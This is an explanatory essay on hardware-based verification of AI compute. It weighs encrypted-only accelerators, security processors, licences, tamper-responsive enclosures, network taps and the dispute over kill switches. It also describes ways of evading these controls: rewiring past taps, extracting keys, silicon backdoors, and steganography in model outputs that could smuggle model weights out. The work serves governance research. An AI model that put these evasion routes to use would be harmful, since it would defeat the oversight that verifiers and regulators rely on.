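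A manufacturer could require owners to install encrypted-only firmware before they get new drivers, repairs or technical support, much as it already requires minimum firmware versions for some features. This would put pressure on a company that trains new models and depends on the latest software. It would put much less pressure on someone who runs one finished model on a stable driver, and none on a smuggler who never had a support contract. An owner could also install the firmware to get a repair and then go back to the older version, unless the update blocked this.

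A regulator could require repeated attestation reports from every registered GPU, since Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can sign statements about their firmware. A missing report, or one showing old firmware, would give the regulator a reason to investigate. The regulator would have to request reports at unpredictable times, because otherwise the owner could install the new firmware just before each one. Because this approach relies on legal enforcement, it works only on owners whom the law can reach.

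A manufacturer cannot remotely force an unwilling owner to adopt encrypted-only operation if the chip starts with its present firmware and needs no fresh permission to work. The owner already has the chip, the firmware file and a compatible driver, which is everything needed to keep using it. The manufacturer could change the chip's behaviour only by getting a new message into it, such as an update or a higher minimum version, and the owner can refuse to deliver that message.

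If a chip already needs licences, its owner can't refuse messages indefinitely, because the chip will eventually stop without a new licence. The regulator can make the next licence valid only on encrypted-only firmware. None of the accelerators in the table has a documented licence requirement, so those already in use would first need one update made with the owner's cooperation. An inspector could supervise that update and, before leaving, check that the chip had recorded the new minimum firmware version. After that, the owner's consent would matter much less.

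### Pairing boards that are already in servers

The update must also specify which security processors each accelerator should trust. The manufacturer could put the root authority's public key inside the new firmware, where NVIDIA's signature would protect it from changes. Every chip of the same model could use the same firmware file. Pairing an accelerator with a specific processor requires a separate record for each accelerator, preferably in fuses. If the chip has no unused fuses, it may have to accept any certified processor, and one stolen identity key could then unlock many boards.

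Petrie and Aarne point out that the security processor could go in one of an NVL72 tray's eight PCIe drive slots, which may not all be in use, and that a modified network card or management controller could also do the job. Any of these options could work for a processor that only issues keys, since it does not have to carry the main traffic. Adding traffic inspection is harder. A processor in a spare slot might read the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such reads from other companies' devices, so the update would have to make an exception for the processor.

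The rest of the server may need changes too. NVIDIA's confidential modes require a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and PCIe encryption needs support from the CPU and any switch between it and the accelerator. The firmware list for a DGX B200 covers more than 20 kinds of component, including switches from Broadcom and retimers from Astera Labs. NVSwitches need an update if they decrypt traffic or if they can connect GPUs that don't encrypt their traffic.

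An older CPU is a serious problem for a keys-only scheme because the CPU's operator could copy the session key. Re-encryption would work better with an older CPU, but it requires installing a processor on the data path. That means rebuilding the connection, which is practical for a card in a PCIe slot but much harder for GPUs on a shared board.

### Updates that disable working hardware

Ordinary updates already carry some risk. NVIDIA warns DGX B200 owners that a heavy workload during an update can make a component "unusable". If a compulsory update disabled one accelerator in 1,000, an owner of 100,000 would lose 100 of them.

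A faulty version would be worse, because rollback protection would stop owners from reinstalling the earlier one. Hopper firmware 1.6.0 increased the risk that a GPU or NVSwitch would disappear from the PCIe bus when the server's power was cycled. If 1.6.0 had permanently blocked earlier versions, owners would have had no way to remove the fault until NVIDIA fixed it in 1.7.0. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by releasing the new firmware first and raising the minimum allowed version only after a few months of use, but until then an unwilling owner could still go back to the old firmware.

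Working chips can also fail attestation. NVIDIA's diagnostics turned off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs, which changed the measurements that attestation verifies and caused the GPUs to fail attestation with certain driver versions. NVIDIA considered these GPUs sound and customers could keep using them, but a security processor that issued keys only after successful attestation would have left them idle. A compulsory scheme would need a quick way to approve such exceptions for individual chips.

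### Waiting for new hardware

Where an update cannot work, a regulator has to wait for new accelerators to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace accelerators without it in frontier AI development:

| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs | 1 to 4 years |
| New accelerators making the old ones uncompetitive for frontier work | 2.7 to 3.9 years |
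| Total | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The timeline starts when the manufacturer begins active work. A manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034, well after the 2027 deployment that Petrie and Aarne wanted.

The time estimate for the first stage is a rough guess, and NVIDIA's record suggests the longer end is more likely. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began researching confidential computing for GPUs around 2019 and shipped it in July 2023, so the first version took roughly four years. But Blackwell, Rubin and the MI455X already have much of the encryption hardware. If they lack only a permanent mode setting and a check on the security processor, one year seems more plausible for them than for a full flexHEG processor.

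The second stage comes from data collected by the research group Epoch AI and assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If no old chips retire, their share of the total after *t* years is

2^(−t / doubling time).

If the stock of chips doubles every year, the old chips' share falls to 15% after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9 years. If it doubles every two years, the shares are 39% and 26%. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the present growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

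Recent projections suggest that newer chips could still displace older ones quickly for now. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reports that Google expects to ship 4.3 million TPUs in 2026, 10 million in 2027 and more than 35 million in 2028. The 2026 chips would then make up less than 9% of the three-year total, and an even smaller share of its computing power if later chips are faster. These are one company's projections, and they exclude the chips it shipped before 2026.

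Delay in the first stage could leave many more TPUs without an encrypted-only mode. By the same figures, if Google needed until the end of 2028 to add one, it would by then have shipped more than 49 million TPUs without it. Even a small share of the total stock is a lot of hardware. The 4.3 million TPUs from 2026 alone are about 270 times the 16,000 GPUs that Meta used to train Llama 3.

Old accelerators also remain useful after they fall behind the frontier. At peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations, the example limit for one training run, in about six days, and will be able to for as long as they work. Displacement therefore helps most with a rule that applies only to the largest runs of the day, and does little to enforce a fixed limit on computation or a ban on running a particular model.

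## Whether the external processor is still needed

A maker that redesigned its accelerators to reject plaintext could also build the rules into the same chip. An accelerator that already checks signatures and enforces an expiry date has nearly everything it needs to check a licence. A regulator could then send a signed licence straight to the accelerator, with no need for a security processor to turn it into session keys.

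The accelerator could probably apply more complicated rules too, since one of the small processors inside an NVIDIA GPU has access to everything on the chip. The external processor then seems to add expense, another part that can fail, and another identity key to steal. It doesn't work as a backup either, because an owner can free the accelerator by defeating either the accelerator's refusal of plaintext or the security processor.

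### How far the argument holds

A regulator that trusts the maker doesn't need an external processor just to require periodic license renewals. Petrie's 2024 licensing design needs no external chip, and Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features after sale, as a commercial precedent.

The case for doing without the external processor is weaker for rules that change. Auditors can check once per chip design that the accelerator always refuses unencrypted data, but each new rule added to the accelerator would require them to inspect new firmware on a closed chip. An external processor's code can be public, and several companies can make the hardware.

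Some evidence suggests that a fixed check can stay small even when it guards a very complicated chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes TrustGuard, a circuit that rechecks an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back any output that doesn't match. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for formal verification. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be much larger if it had to recheck a GPU's work.

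Whether the external chip improves security depends on how much open auditing helps. Suppose the refusal of plaintext has a 5% chance of containing a usable flaw. Suppose also that the rule-checking code has a 10% chance on a closed accelerator, but only 4% on an open processor. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is:

rules on the accelerator: 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

rules on an external processor: 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%

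But the owner might also extract the external processor's identity key. A 5% chance of that raises the second figure to 13.4%, and if the chance is above about 6%, the external processor makes security worse. All of these inputs are guesses, since nobody has measured the real values.

The external processor adds a cost, though probably a modest one. If cryptographic methods become obsolete, a separate chip is cheaper to replace than an accelerator, but replacing it doesn't update the accelerator's own signature check.

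### If the accelerator's maker is hostile

The maker of the accelerators might side with their owner. For example, one state might want to verify a rival's data centres when the rival's own companies make the accelerators. If the maker built in a secret way to stop the accelerators from refusing plaintext, the external processor could do nothing about it, however open its design.

Inspecting the accelerator may not reveal a backdoor. Cankaya describes backdoors that researchers made by changing only the doping of the silicon, without adding circuits, so that even an electron microscope would have great difficulty finding them. Any defense that relies on the accelerator to refuse unauthorized connections therefore fails if its maker has built in such a backdoor. The external processor is then useful only if an enclosure or guards prevent anyone from rewiring the links.

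A maker might instead act against the owner. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator raised this concern about NVIDIA's H20 chips, alleging that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. An external processor that the owner trusts could be quite useful here. If it inspected all traffic, it could block unexpected messages to and from the accelerator, but it could not stop a hidden timer inside the chip.

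Cankaya doubts that two rival states could both trust the external processor. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An open, separate processor is easier to trust than a GPU, but that may not be enough for a treaty. Petrie and Aarne propose taking a majority vote among processors from three manufacturers, which is more promising because no party has to trust all three.

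### Security blocks inside the accelerator

The strongest design without an external processor is Petrie's, which uses thousands of security blocks that each check licences independently. An attacker usually needs only one success, but Petrie argues that an owner trying to defeat this design would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

If a chip had 10,000 blocks and each took ten minutes to alter, disabling just over half would take one machine about 35 days of non-stop work. Doing the same to 10,000 chips would take about 950 machine-years.

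This protection applies only to physical attacks on individual blocks. If all the blocks share one design, a single logical flaw could defeat them all, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. In one variant, which uses no cryptography, each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows. A valid licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most half of the bits and needs about 2²⁵ guesses to fake the next licence, which takes about a year at one guess a second.

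Rewiring does not defeat security blocks, because they don't depend on where the data comes from. In the main design they also hold no secret key for the owner to extract. But they control only whether a chip runs. Petrie suggests that later versions could require licences for particular models or workloads. Until then, a limit on cluster size still needs something that controls the links.

In Ansari's comparison, the blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure. The blocks also have to be built into new chips, so deploying them widely would take years, as with built-in flexHEG hardware.

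### Enclosure or encryption

If an enclosure around both chips keeps the owner away from the wires, the accelerator needs no changes. An enclosure is therefore more useful than encryption against a hostile maker, provided every cable passes through the security processor and no radio signal gets out.

Encryption is more useful after a break-in, because an enclosure has to destroy an ordinary accelerator before the owner can take it out. Petrie and Aarne suggest charged capacitors, which a company could add to existing accelerators and which would burn out critical parts of the chip. A false alarm would then destroy the accelerator, whereas an encrypted-only accelerator can stay idle until someone pairs it again.

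The need for repairs is another reason to prefer encryption. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a rack of 72 GPUs would have one about every 26 days. If one in ten required a new GPU, the rack would need about seven replacements in five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside the enclosure. They think this would suit an NVL72 rack better than Google's TPU networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routing. With link encryption, a technician could open the rack, replace the part and have the new one paired.

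Air cooling makes sealing even harder because the enclosure needs holes. Petrie and Aarne propose filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio sensors to detect changes in its shape. Encryption avoids this problem but requires a redesigned or updated accelerator, so an enclosure is the more realistic option for chips without encryption circuits.

### Network taps that need no shared trust

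Network taps copy traffic from a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from Oxford's AI governance group, propose a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. Together with the MIRI working paper, it gives a verification system with four steps:

1. The device replaces free fields in each packet's header with random numbers and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't hide messages in either.
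2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives.
3. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The data goes into an isolated room inside the data centre. Three sets of computers, which the operator, the verifier and a third party each trust separately, rerun the work. They release a verdict only if they agree.

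The two sides both have to trust only simple optical parts, such as two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. They don't need a digital chip that both trust.

Rewiring is still a serious threat because a cable that bypasses the taps defeats them. The design relies on guards, cameras and inspections to prevent rewiring. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts needed to block hidden signals, such as radio, would cost less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

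The taps themselves could be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at a data centre's boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, and optical taps inside it 0.2% to 1.5%. Copper NVLink cables are much harder to tap. Cankaya expects this to require help from the makers of switches or signal-repeating chips, and to take at least a year before manufacturing can start. Optical taps would also be slow to deploy worldwide, because they would need about 390,000 optical switches and forecasts put 2029 production at little more than 50,000.

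Hidden messages in the AI's own answers are another weakness. If reruns allow for small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Reruns that reproduce every bit would mostly close this channel.

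Taps also detect cheating without preventing it, so they suit covert adversaries, which cheat only if they expect not to be caught. If a state expels the inspectors, accelerators monitored by taps still work normally, whereas accelerators that accept only encrypted traffic would keep rejecting plaintext.

### When encryption blinds the taps

Encryption is no obstacle if it ends before the tap. Internet traffic usually arrives encrypted, but the operator can decrypt it at a gateway and place the tap behind the gateway. If internal links are encrypted with keys the operator holds, the tap hashes the ciphertext and the operator stores the keys, so the computers in the isolated room can decrypt the data after the session ends.

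A tap can't read encrypted traffic if the operator can't get the keys, and confidential computing is meant to keep the keys from the operator. Cankaya points out that if the keys exist only inside protected hardware and disappear after the session, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them. An encrypted-only accelerator is also designed to keep its keys from its owner, who could otherwise use them to bypass the security processor. The protection against rewiring would therefore make the traffic unreadable to any tap on the same link.

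This may make little difference on NVLink, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) already describes taps at that level as very difficult. Taps at the boundary can still work if traffic there is readable, but not if customers encrypt their data all the way to the GPU. Cankaya acknowledges that this kind of privacy conflicts with verification.

The security processor could release a session's keys to the isolated room after the session ends. It should never release a key still in use, because anyone who held it could forge messages. The keys take up almost no space, but one H100's NVLink traffic at full speed amounts to about 78 million GB a day, which is far too much to store.

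The operator could instead keep the inputs and let the verifier recompute the traffic. AES-GCM always produces the same ciphertext from the same key, nonce and message, so the verifier could rerun the job, encrypt the result with the released key and compare its hash with the tap's. A single rounding difference would change the hash, so the operator would have to log details such as the software version and batch size, which Cankaya argues are enough for an exact rerun.

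An operator could also hide information in the choice of keys by trying many until the first few bits of ciphertext matched part of a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that each side commit to a random number before either reveals theirs, and that the two numbers together determine the key.

Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a statement about data without revealing the data. These proofs are still slow to generate. Proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took about 13 minutes on an A100.

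Limiting bandwidth from outside avoids the problem because it works whether or not anyone can read the traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected training and inference differently, and mentions a prototype from Amodo that limits the bandwidth of a server tray. Bandwidth limits could hinder training, but they would not reveal what a model was doing.

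| Design | What people must trust | What rewiring achieves | Readiness | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted-only accelerator with external processor | The accelerator's refusal and the processor | Nothing, if the refusal works | Encryption exists; compulsory use and pairing do not | Some, if firmware can enforce it |
| Security blocks | The chip's design and factory, and the licence signers | Nothing | Design on paper | No |
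| Enclosure around accelerator and processor | The enclosure and the processor | Everything after a break-in, unless the chip is destroyed | Sold for small security modules, not accelerators | Yes, with work on cooling and repairs |
| Network taps | Guards, optical parts and each side's own computers | Hidden work, if nobody notices the new cable | Parts exist; the full system needs building and testing | Yes |

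None of these is ready to enforce a rule. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms in general as mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

### The dispute over kill switches

Security blocks, expiring keys and licences all let someone stop an accelerator against its owner's wishes. NVIDIA opposes any such control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025. American legislators were then proposing location checks for exported AI chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes.

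Reber argues that a built-in control is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, which good security avoids by using several layers. Medical scanners and air-traffic radar also use NVIDIA's GPUs, so the damage could spread well beyond AI. Reber rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's user controls that feature.

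His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption but gave the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users less willing to trust it.

The Clipper analogy fits some designs better than others. Clipper let the government read messages, whereas a licensing authority can only grant or refuse permission. A security processor that issues keys doesn't have to keep copies. Releasing session keys to a verifier is much closer to Clipper, which is a good reason to keep those keys inside the isolated room. The warning about a single point of failure applies to every design with one root key.

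Supporters of the American bill say that NVIDIA is attacking something the bill doesn't require. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that forbids interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. This is a fair defence of location checks, but not of an encrypted-only accelerator, which can stop working when its keys expire.

Advocates of flexHEG instead defend open controls. The think tank IFP published a proposal for a three-year, $30 million programme to develop a prototype with a guarantee processor, an enclosure and an interlock. According to the proposal, open development would let independent researchers check for backdoors. That answers Reber's objection to secret controls, but an owner may still object to an open control that someone else operates.

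A further step is to share authority over the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set them. An owner who sets the rules needn't fear an outside kill switch, and requiring a quorum prevents one government from acting alone. However, Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. It has no prototype, and there is no settled answer to what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. The design principle is reasonable, but its advocates haven't yet shown that it would work during a political crisis.

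The control is easier to see and inspect in an external processor than in a hidden GPU function, but using an external processor doesn't make the owner less dependent on whoever issues the permissions.

### Matching the design to the adversary

It may also be possible to put the switch outside the computer. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches. They consider monitored facilities technically sufficient to prevent violations, because the operator can cut the power to a whole building as a last resort. This works only if the operator is still willing to cut the power when asked.

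No combination below would reliably restrain a state that makes its own accelerators and openly expels inspectors. In other cases, the choice of combination depends mainly on whether the verifier trusts the accelerator's maker and whether the owner still cares about being caught.

| Combination | Adversary it suits |
|---|---|
| Licence check in the accelerator, no external processor | A company under domestic regulation, when the rule is simple and the regulator trusts the maker |
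| Encrypted-only accelerator with external processor | A company or covert state, when the rules will change and the verifier trusts the accelerator's refusal |
| Ordinary accelerator and external processor in an inspected enclosure | A covert owner, when the verifier distrusts the accelerator's maker |
| Network taps, guards and bandwidth limits | A covert rival state with existing chips, when neither side trusts the other's hardware |
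| Security blocks, with an external processor for cluster rules | Thieves, smugglers and perhaps an overt state, when the verifier trusts the chip's design and factory |
| Encrypted-only accelerator with security blocks and a tamper-responsive enclosure | An overt state that depends on accelerators from a maker the verifier trusts |
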